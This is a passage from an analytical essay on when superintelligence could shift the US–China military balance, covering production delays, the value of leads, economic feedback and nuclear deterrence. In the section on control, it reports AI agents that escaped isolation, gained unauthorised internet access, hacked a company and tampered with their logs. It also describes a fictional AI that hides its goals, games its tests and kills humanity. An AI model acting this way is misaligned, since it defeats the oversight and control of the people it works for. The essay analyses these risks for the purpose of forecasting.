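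There could also be a fixed lag of a few years before extra research effort produces new technology. Forethought treats this as a minor complication because the lag would postpone the fast decade, not cancel it. But the conversion delay depends heavily on when that decade starts. In the running example, a three-year lag would put the first results in 2034, not counting time for production.

Part of Forethought's reply to these worries is that overall progress is an average. Even if medicine stood still, mathematics and computer science could advance fast enough to bring the total to a century's worth. But a century of progress in pure mathematics would not necessarily give a defence ministry a better torpedo. Weapons depend on materials, engines, explosives and sensors, and engineers have to test many of those physically.

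Forethought's other replies apply better here. AI researchers could sharply cut the number of tests by reusing old data, replacing some experiments with simulations, and spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on planning the most useful remaining tests. But an army would still want to know whether a missile worked after a month in salt air, and that test can't be shortened very much.

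Forethought illustrates a tenfold acceleration by imagining the Manhattan Project starting in October 1926 and the bomb falling on Hiroshima three months later. The real project took about three years, much of it spent building the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. The Americans would still have needed those plants even if they had had a finished bomb design in 1942. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulation could prevent even superhuman AI from speeding up technology much.

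The fastest gains might therefore come from new software for old weapons. A better targeting program could improve missiles already in storage, and it would need testing but no new factory. Biological weapons are an exception, because a virus spreads by itself while people must manufacture and administer vaccines. But a pathogen that also threatened the attacker's own population would be a poor weapon.

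### Robots, drones and the industrial explosion

Mass production needs the most physical work, and estimates of the conversion delay differ most at this stage. Forethought calls a rapid and sustained increase in industry's growth rate an "industrial explosion". At present, extra machines are of limited use without extra people to run them. If AI and dexterous robots could do nearly all skilled work, factories could produce robots that build mines, power stations and more factories. Industry would then grow by reinvesting its output, no longer limited by a shortage of workers.

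How fast it would grow is very uncertain. In one of Forethought's examples, automated factories could double in number every two years if all of them made more factories. Only three quarters do at any time, so the total doubles about every two and a half years. In another example, a $100,000 robot replaces human work worth $250,000 a year because it runs almost around the clock. After running costs of $25,000 a year, it earns enough to buy a second robot in less than six months.

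Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses a different method in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). He estimates how quickly an economy could copy itself if labour were free, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. He gets a doubling time of roughly a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week.

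| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that copy themselves | 2.5 years | 8.3 years |
| Binder's input-output tables | About 1 year | 3.3 years |
| Robots that pay for their own replacements | Under 6 months | Under 20 months |
| Davidson and MacAskill's extreme case | 1 week | 3.3 weeks |

A person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum liked the work but objected that it shows an industrial explosion is possible and does little to establish how likely one is. The same objection applies to the whole table. The weekly figure is also hard to imagine early on. Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines replicate without them, and finally factories build things atom by atom. A military forecast depends mostly on the start of this process. Forethought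 itself expects that start to be fairly gradual because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 16 million drones in 2025. They then consider how fast annual production could be by the end of 2030 if demand soared at the end of 2027. They think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year seems clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. For drones, they think 100 to 200 million a year seems achievable, but a billion looks hard.

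New factories cause much of the delay. China can build one in six to nine months at best, while most Western countries need two years or more. Converting a car plant instead takes six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The precision gears between a robot's motors and its joints are another obstacle, because the world's current supply would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

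The Second World War gives some idea of how far urgency can speed up production. American production of fighter planes had been growing by 25 per cent a year, and during the war it nearly tripled each year. But synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into a real industry, even with enormous government funding.

Aschenbrenner imagines the leading power making "billions of drones", more than Denain and Rivière would expect within three years. But they assume that ordinary engineers and managers run everything, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Their estimates are a sensible guide to a conversion delay in which superintelligence designs the weapons but doesn't organise the factories. If it did both, production would probably rise faster, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

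Small drones could come sooner than humanoid robots. During the war in Ukraine, production of drones that pilots steer through a video feed passed two million a year, and it began in workshops rather than purpose-built factories. A state with much better guidance software could install it in drones like these while still building its factories for humanoid robots.

The first country to reach superintelligence might not be the first to mass-produce weapons. If a new factory takes eight months to build in China and two years in the United States, the Americans lose 16 months on construction alone, unless they convert old plants. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a country could lose the race to AGI and still dominate industry. Forethought's earlier paper suggests that authoritarian governments might grow faster because they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules.

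The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* assumes a much faster conversion. In the version where the race continues, an AI that outperforms the best human coders appears in March 2027, and superintelligence follows in December. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's summary on Astral Codex Ten, places superintelligence slightly later, by early 2028, and has AI automating most of the economy one to two years after that, by about 2029.

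Cyber power comes first in this scenario, and robots arrive much later. The US government takes notice in early 2027, possibly because it sees that AI could give a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare. A six-year integration programme that started in mid-2027, when AI passes human level, would finish in 2033. By then the economy would have been mostly automated for about four years, so armed forces would have little reason to complete the programme.

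The scenario's one to two years is considerably less time than Denain and Rivière allow for producing a few million humanoid robots. The difference may partly depend on what "automated" means, since AI could take over most office work without robots. But missiles and drones are made in the physical part of the economy, where the scenario's dates are hardest to believe.

### Countermeasures and resupply

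A new weapon may not keep working, as jamming and decoys in Ukraine have shown. Weisiger adds that any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, and that modern firepower is too intense for it to survive for long. An army with the best AI would need a constant flow of new drones and sensors, so the rate of resupply would limit what the AI could achieve.

Weisiger also questions the Gulf War comparison. He accepts that an army unprepared for modern war stands little chance against a first-rate one, as the Iraq War showed again in 2003. But he expects AGI to give a much smaller advantage over a modern army that doesn't use it, partly because weaker AI would already provide many of the benefits of speed. China and the United States are both much harder opponents than Iraq was.

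Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner could answer that the responses would come too late. Suppose a rival needs six months to build a jammer against a new drone. If the leader's research runs ten times faster than normal, the leader makes five years of progress in that time and can replace the drone before the jammer arrives. This argument is convincing for anything the leader can change with a software update. For hardware, each new design means retooling a factory, so a country that redesigned its drone every month might have the best drone in the world but very few of them. The two writers therefore disagree largely about how quickly factories can switch products.

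Even a clear victory might achieve less than the victor hoped. Weisiger notes that the United States failed to establish the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military power. AI could let a forecaster predict who would win a war without making the politics afterwards any easier.

### A six-year conversion delay

A fast takeoff can't bring the first shift forward if conversion takes as long as integration. Conversion could plausibly take six years: two for extra research to produce usable designs, one for field tests, and three for production to reach a large scale. Forethought's possible lag and Denain and Rivière's three-year horizon make these figures reasonable, though a government in a hurry would try to overlap the stages.

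In the running example, superintelligence arrives in 2031 after a one-year takeoff, so the new weapons would shift the balance in 2037. The first shift comes in 2036, when armed forces finish integrating human-level AI. If the takeoff lasted one day, the two routes would finish at almost the same time. The table shows how much earlier the first shift comes with a one-year takeoff than with a ten-year takeoff, for different conversion delays.

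| Conversion delay | First shift after a one-year takeoff | First shift after a ten-year takeoff | Effect of the faster takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Mid-2031 | 2036 | 4.5 years earlier |
| 2 years | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years earlier |
| 4 years | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year earlier |
| 6 years | 2036 | 2036 | None |

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. Two people can therefore agree about AI research and still disagree about its military effects. Both might think AI could overcome every research bottleneck within months, but one might expect building the factories to take six years.

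The six-year figure is for physical weapons. If a cyberattack could shift the balance by itself, the relevant delay is closer to the six months in the top row, however slowly factories expand. Before choosing a row, a forecaster has to decide whether hacking and better advice would be enough to shift the balance.

Superintelligence might also speed up ordinary integration. If it doubled the pace from 2031, the remaining five years of work would take two and a half, and armed forces would finish in mid-2033. The first shift would then come two and a half years sooner than after a slow takeoff. The new weapons would still be three and a half years away at that point, so the state would first benefit from superintelligence through the integration programme.

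### Control as a condition of advantage

A state gains from superintelligence only if it keeps control of the system after giving it access to networks, factories and weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage could place itself at the top of a new international hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped control might take that place instead. They consider any analysis that leaves out this possibility "drastically incomplete". Hendrycks and his co-authors, who expect superintelligence to provide great military power, also warn that one state's loss of control would endanger every other state.

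Chan and colleagues describe a milder failure that has already happened. OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A military system that behaved this way might attack a rival's network when told only to map it, which could draw its government into a war it hadn't chosen.

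*AI 2027* describes a worse case. Its fictional Agent-4 has goals that differ from its developer's, but it does most of its work as instructed because the developer would otherwise notice and retrain it. It can also recognise the tests meant to catch it, since they are shorter and simpler than its real work. A government with a system like this could watch many successful military demonstrations and learn very little about whether the system was under its control.

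In one ending of AI 2027, the United States uses its superintelligence to industrialise quickly and build large numbers of robots, while the AI deceives it. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills all humans with a biological weapon. This scenario is fictional, and many experts would consider it very unlikely, but robots that gave a state a military advantage would also allow the AI to manage without people. The risk from losing control of the AI would therefore grow along with the expected advantage.

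A forecast of the military balance between two states has to include the chance that the first to reach superintelligence loses control of it. Suppose a forecaster gives the United States an 80 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first and China a 20 per cent chance, and thinks either would have a one-in-four chance of losing control. The United States then has a 60 per cent chance of gaining the advantage, and China has a 15 per cent chance. In the remaining 25 per cent of cases, the country that reached superintelligence first loses control and does not gain the advantage.

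The one-in-four figure is only an illustration, but a figure of zero would be hard to defend. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

A loss of control might also help the country that was behind. Rendall and colleagues mention a suggestion that an escaped AI could send its source code and engineering instructions to weaker governments and promise to help them dominate the world. The intelligence agencies in *AI 2027* similarly worry that a rogue AI might seek a foreign adversary's protection. The balance could then shift at about the forecast date, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

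Keeping control would take time. Aschenbrenner thinks a leading country might have to pause for six months during the rapid improvement to make sure its systems were safe, which would move the first shift in the running example from 2033 to mid-2033. Checking what the system does afterwards could take much longer. A cautious government might have people inspect every weapon design, limit the AI's access to factories, and test each new system before connecting it to a military network. If those checks added four years to the two-year conversion delay, armed forces would finish integrating human-level AI first.

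## What a lead is worth at different takeoff speeds

A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it still has to be far enough ahead of its rivals to benefit. A six-month lead might win a war or hardly matter, depending on how much AI improves in that time and how long each side takes to turn the improvement into military power.

### Takeoff length and the usual gap between rivals

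In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of takeoff with the gap between the frontrunner and its nearest competitor. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will get overwhelmingly far ahead. At intermediate speeds, either could happen.

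To see how long such gaps usually are, Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century technologies that the superpowers wanted for military or symbolic value, including the atomic bomb. The second country trailed the first by about 1, 4, 4, 36, 49 and 60 months. The figures below show in how many of these cases an AI leader with the same head start would finish takeoff before its rival began.

| Takeoff interval | Cases in which the leader finishes first |
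|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 6 of 6 |
| 3 months | 5 of 6 |
| 1 year | 3 of 6 |
| 2 years | 3 of 6 |
| 4 years | 2 of 6 |
| 10 years | 0 of 6 |

None of the gaps falls between four months and three years, so on this evidence the odds of a single frontrunner are about even whether takeoff lasts one year or two. But six cases are a very small sample, and AI may spread differently from rockets and bombs. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison because they need no new physical infrastructure, and mathematicians often publish them for anyone to use.

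A long lead doesn't guarantee dominance either. The United States had the atomic bomb for 49 months before the Soviet Union tested one, but still couldn't impose its will on Moscow. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by Katja Grace (2014), readers argued about why. One thought the Americans could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. The United States had very few atomic bombs at first.

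A third reader pointed out that a government with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably not take the gamble. A country can therefore have a large enough lead to win a war and not use it, because it isn't sure the lead is large enough.

### Six months of progress and six months on the calendar

If AI makes military research ten times faster, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at the old pace. That might be the difference between two generations of drone, whereas a six-month lead without the speedup would amount to a few minor upgrades.

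Situational Awareness claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead over Iraq in 1991. If research ran at ten times the old pace, a lead would have to be two to three years to match that gap. A one-year lead would be enough only if research ran 20 to 30 times faster, and a six-month lead only if it ran 40 to 60 times faster. But Aschenbrenner thinks even a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because it could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. That argument depends on a very short conversion delay.

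A faster takeoff makes a six-month lead more valuable without lengthening it. Suppose the leader reaches superintelligence in January 2031, its rival reaches it in July, and each needs two years to convert it into usable military power. The leader has that power in January 2033, and the rival has it six months later. If the rival could convert in 18 months, both would have it in January 2033 and the leader would have no window in which to use its lead.

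Even six months is short for a conventional war. In 1990 and 1991 the coalition spent more than five months gathering its forces before it attacked Iraq. A country that started to prepare only after its new weapons worked could use up most of a six-month lead before it attacked. A cyberattack or a threat might take only days, so a short lead is worth more to a state that plans to use either.

After July 2033 both sides have the new weapons, and the leader's remaining advantage is in numbers and newer designs. The advantage in numbers depends on how fast production grows. With a six-month head start, the leader produces about 1.4 times as much as the other side if output doubles every year, and four times as much if it doubles every three months. By the crude rule that attackers need to outnumber dug-in troops by three to five times, 1.4 times is too few, but four times might be enough.

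### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead in a slow takeoff

Bostrom's comparison implies that a slow takeoff would probably leave several powers competing. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one AI project might still get far enough ahead to take over the world. Following Christiano, he assumed that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and he gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

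He begins by claiming that, several times since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete about a decade later. In a fight between aircraft built 30 years apart, only a shortage of ammunition would limit the newer ones. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the whole world of 1910.

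If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year lead shrinks to between three years and about four months. Kokotajlo thinks leads of that length are common in technology. He also thinks a leading project could keep one, because leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. AI companies can also go for years without making a profit, so a leader doesn't have to sell inventions that others would copy.

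Critics had told him that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered that every project can use public inventions, but the leader also has secret ones that no other project can use. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most to work with, even if its competitors together discover far more.

Kokotajlo imagines a leader that starts a year ahead but is only six months ahead midway through takeoff. He says those six months would be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. The lead meets his 30-year standard only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

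One commenter objected to the German example, arguing that the Germany of 1939 depended on foreign trade and on industry that the world of 1910 couldn't provide. Its reserves of fuel and munitions would have run out before it finished conquering western Europe, and the factories of 1910 couldn't have replaced them. Kokotajlo first replied that Germany would have seized what it needed before its economy collapsed, but later conceded that the commenter might be right.

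The same commenter mentioned Afghanistan, where in 2001 most of the serious weapons dated from a war that ended in 1989. The United States had an enormous technological lead and still suffered a political defeat. Both examples suggest that a technological lead is worth less to a state that can't supply its forces or can't achieve its goals by winning battles.

### The mistake Kokotajlo found

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo himself later identified a different flaw, which was that he had confused leads measured in secret ideas with leads measured in time. "Clock-time leads shrink automatically as the pace of innovation speeds up," he writes, because if everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

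Suppose a leader has 12 secret ideas and its rival gains one idea a month, so the rival is a year behind. If public research then makes the rival ten times faster, it needs only about five weeks to find 12 ideas. The leader's lead in time has fallen by 90 per cent, even though it has kept all its secrets.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one starts three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. He then supposes that the leader takes 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research and discovers only 10 per cent itself. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

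He concludes that a project responsible for only a small share of world progress would find it very hard to keep a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff. All else equal, doing so would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He still thinks a lead of four months to three years would be enough for a decisive advantage, but he withdrew the argument that a leader could easily keep such a lead.

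The correction matters less if one project does much of the research. Kokotajlo thinks a corporation that did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still gain a decisive advantage. He also reports that Christiano finds it plausible that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. In the reading group, Christiano had noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 1,000 times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. A great power starts out much larger than such a team.

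When both sides accelerate without sharing anything, the leader's advantage in quality can grow large while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose two laboratories have the same number of chips and the second automates AI research six months after the first. The table compares the quality of their software if it doubles every four and a half months, and if its growth accelerates according to the average exponents from the equation for software progress.

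| Months since the leader automated AI research | Leader's software advantage, steady progress | Leader's software advantage, accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 times | 2.6 times |
| 12 | 2.5 times | 4.9 times |
| 17 | 2.5 times | 35 times |

The second laboratory is six months behind in every row. The table does not show whether software that is 35 times better would win a war, but the leader would have only six months to use that advantage before its rival had the same software.

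A commenter on the review asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered that it might and that a model based on ideas would probably be better. Both matter for armed forces, because the lead in ideas affects how much better the leader's weapons are, and the lead in time limits how long the leader can exploit them.

### A narrow lead in the right field

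A state may not need to be far ahead in everything. Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) argues that an AI could gain a decisive advantage if one of its offensive abilities exceeded humanity's defences, even without a sudden rise in general intelligence. In his example, an AI is better at biological attack than people are at biological defence, and has moderate skill in logistics and production. It releases plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to take over abandoned facilities.

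Sotala thinks a small edge might be enough because attack is often easier than defence. Drawing on the security writer Bruce Schneier, he notes that defenders have to stop every attack, while an attacker has to succeed only once. But Schneier observes that society usually wins anyway, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy the social system.

Sotala wrote about an AI acting for itself, and some of his conditions are harder for a state to meet. The attacker must be able to rebuild afterwards, so an AI that needs electricity from human-run power stations has to leave them working. The attack must also spare whatever the attacker depends on. A disease that can't infect an AI could infect an attacking state's own citizens. A state that buys drone components from its rival would also damage its own forces by destroying the rival's factories.

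Cyber operations fit Sotala's argument better. An attacker can choose its targets more precisely than it can with a biological virus, and a few weeks' lead in finding software flaws might be enough to break into a network. A country might be level with its rival in general AI but four months ahead in the one skill a particular attack requires, and a forecaster who treats the lead as one number could miss this.

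### What widens or closes a lead

Kokotajlo's analogy assumes cars with identical engines, but rival states may have very different amounts of computing power. The average exponents imply that a laboratory with half as many chips takes about 2.6 times as long to make the same progress, because it can run only half as many AI researchers at any level of software. The leader needs about 17 months after automating AI research to reach ten times today's pace of progress. The table shows when a rival would reach that pace if it automated research six months after the leader.

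| Rival's position | Months after the leader automated research | Lead at that point |
|---|---|---|
| As many chips as the leader | 23 | 6 months |
| Half as many chips | 51 | 34 months |
| Half as many chips, but steals the leader's software in month 12 | 25 | 8 months |

Unequal computing power can therefore turn a short lead into a long one, even when measured in calendar time. The calculation assumes that each side's stock of chips stays fixed and that neither side learns from the other, so 34 months is close to the longest lead that this difference in computing power could produce. If the rival doubled its computing power, the lead would stop growing.

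The last row shows why theft matters. A rival that copies the leader's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the methods for improving them gains a year's progress in a day. The rival still has fewer chips, so it immediately starts to fall behind again. Situational Awareness warns that China could steal an automated AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion and reach superintelligence first by taking fewer precautions.

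Precautions use up a lead. If the leading country is six months ahead and pauses for six months to check that its systems are safe, its rival catches up. With a two-month lead, the same pause would put it four months behind. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with only a two-month lead would almost certainly not pause.

Secrecy protects a lead, but Kokotajlo's review points out that a project that refuses to sell its inventions earns less and might lose to competitors that sell theirs. A project that is known to be ahead also attracts talent and investment more easily. A large company may also lobby for regulations that slow its competitors down.

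Bostrom adds that a project run by AI would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe or hire away. He also thinks a follower can fall too far behind to copy the leader. Its spies might then steal designs that it could not understand or build.

Leaks would probably do less to close a lead in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. If a leader loses one important secret a year, its rival learns ten of them during a ten-year takeoff and one during a one-year takeoff. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review similarly argues that if spying can't speed up as much as research, secrets are easier to keep than in earlier periods of rapid progress. Kokotajlo agrees that this probably makes a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but doesn't know whether the effect is strong enough to outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

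Companies also give away part of their lead when they publish model weights. If a company finishes a model in January and lets anyone download it in May, a foreign army that can run the model is at most four months behind on that model. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that many Chinese models were little more than copies of American open releases, citing Yi-34B, which had nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. A released model helps a rival less if the company has already built a much better model and kept it private, which is more likely when progress is fast.

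Sabotage can change a lead without transferring any knowledge. If an attack destroys equipment that the leader needs eight months to replace, a six-month lead becomes a two-month deficit. The leader can also sabotage its rival. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging, whatever its rival does, so both sabotage and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

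### When a lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report published in February, examines when an early lead in AGI would keep growing instead of fading. It models two economic blocs and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap tends to close as technology spreads and the follower invests, but each can also widen the others.

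A lead can reinforce itself in three ways. Better AI may directly speed up the development of still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. Wide use may generate experience that improves the technology, which then encourages wider use. The richer bloc may also spend its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and grow richer still.

When hardware is plentiful, the second process produces a lasting lead if:

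learning from use × adoption of better AI > fading of the quality gap × fading of the usage gap

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, both gaps fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, but learning and adoption are both very strong, at 0.9. The product of learning and adoption is 0.81 and the product of the two fade rates is 0.04, so the lead grows without an intelligence explosion. In another case, learning is 0.05, adoption is 0.1 and both gaps fade at 0.25 a year. The first product is then 0.005 and the second is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

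A hardware shortage can limit a leader's advantage. In a third case, learning is 0.2, adoption is 0.4 and both gaps fade at 0.15. The lead would keep growing if chips were plentiful, but the shortage keeps it limited. A shortage can also protect the leader if the leader buys new capacity faster than the follower can afford to.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. About 20 per cent moved back towards parity, and that share hardly changed with the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly made extreme outcomes more common. Where investment responded quickly to productivity, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent with a 24-month one.

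These percentages aren't probabilities for the real world, because they depend on Sytsma's choice to draw the parameter for self-improvement evenly from –0.3 to 0.5. With that range, more than 60 per cent of the draws included an intelligence explosion from the start, and those draws account for 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps. In runs where the lead grew but didn't reach 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

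The simulations are more useful for comparing responses. Sytsma lets the follower act once the leader is five times as rich, for example by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. A medium-strength version prevents a 100-fold gap in 68 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 per cent of cases with one. A strong version raises those figures to 93 and 12 per cent. If the follower acts earlier, the strong version works in about a quarter of the intelligence-explosion cases. A bloc with a fifth of its rival's income would probably struggle to impose such controls, which is another reason to act early.

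Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would bring military dominance. His model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. Even with an intelligence explosion, the 100-fold gap takes about ten years on average to appear. In the running example, the first shift in the military balance comes within three to six years of human-level AI, so the economic feedback he describes would probably affect the size of a later shift more than the date of the first.

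### Measuring the gap between the United States and China

The easiest gap to measure is between models that companies have released. An analyst takes the best Chinese model's score on a test and looks up when an American model first reached it. If a Chinese model scores 60 in September and an American model first scored 60 in March, China is six months behind on that test. The gap could differ on another test, and it doesn't cover models that either country keeps private.

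Aschenbrenner judged in 2024 that Chinese models were at best as good as those of second-tier American labs. He thought better algorithms might soon be worth as much to the United States as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, provided its labs stopped China from stealing them. The field has since changed too much for this to be a current estimate, but his comparison also covers inputs that a test score leaves out, such as algorithms.

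He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B offered two to three times less performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. But China had the advantage in electricity, having added roughly as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States had in total. He expected power to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would. A country could therefore be behind on models and chips and still be better placed to expand.

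A smaller gap between two countries' models doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in how widely they use AI. Sytsma makes this point about the Chinese company DeepSeek in a post that shares his report's title. DeepSeek's efficiency gains helped close the capability gap, but such gains don't necessarily close the gap in deployment and do nothing to close the gap in infrastructure.

CNAS (2026) likewise argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The first to build it would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which could be unworkable for some tasks.

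The country that reaches superintelligence first could still fall behind in producing weapons that need new factories. If China builds a factory 16 months faster than the United States, it would open its first new drone factory ten months before the United States does, despite reaching superintelligence six months later.

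## Whether nuclear deterrence limits the shift

A country with better drones, faster factories and a long lead in AI could still be deterred from attacking a nuclear-armed rival. Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear deterrence was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. If superintelligence doesn't remove that ability, even overwhelming conventional superiority may leave the great-power balance largely intact.

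### What conventional superiority could achieve

The political scientist James Fearon makes this case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and Perry World House commissioned. His definition of "AGI" includes superintelligence. Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate its cities. Nuclear missiles can reach those cities whichever army is winning, so the losing side can still do terrible damage.

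Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a very small economy. In the past, a determined great power could have overrun it unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make an invasion extremely dangerous, and American superiority in tanks, soldiers and warheads hasn't stopped its weapons programme. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, the United States would face much the same problem.

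He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more, as it probably would if its own survival were at stake.

Conventional superiority would still matter where the stakes are lower. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country take territory from an opponent without nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He accepts that it could also help a country take marginal territory from a nuclear-armed opponent. Taiwan is a harder case because both the United States and China care deeply about it. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack. The balance could therefore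 shift enough to decide who controls Taiwan without making it safe for the United States or China to invade the other.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines millions of missile interceptors and claims that the leader's advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

### Three ways to remove a second strike

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed what it would take to overcome nuclear deterrence in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. An attacker would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, stop the rival's leaders from ordering a launch, or intercept nearly every warhead.

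Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because they patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels well underwater, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. To find them, AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for surface wakes. The rival could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines underwater as decoys. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could lose most of its large cities.

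AI looks more promising against the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. Winter-Levy notes that the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and that China parades its launchers in public, which provides pictures for training recognition software. In published models of an attack on these launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so the size of that area determines how many warheads the attacker needs.

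Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and the attacker last saw it 30 minutes ago. It could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI cut the gap between sightings to three minutes, the area would shrink to about 28 square kilometres. The real areas would be smaller because launchers usually keep to roads. Driving at 90 kilometres an hour would make either area more than twice as large, so faster trucks are a useful countermeasure that needs no AI.

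Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command networks the most plausible way for AI to weaken a second strike, and the hardest to assess. The American network alone includes more than 150 systems, among them satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where they might survive even a direct nuclear hit. A cyberattack could delay an order to retaliate while the attacker hunted for submarines and launchers.

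Delaying retaliation wouldn't be enough to make the attacker safe. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to start retaliation automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Fearon adds that a country can repair its communications, so the attacker would also have to destroy the country's weapons or overthrow its government before the repairs were finished.

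Missile defence has to work in under 30 minutes, against missiles that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and release decoys along with real warheads. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even a system that stopped 99 per cent of warheads would, on average, let through three out of 300.

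### Fearon's argument

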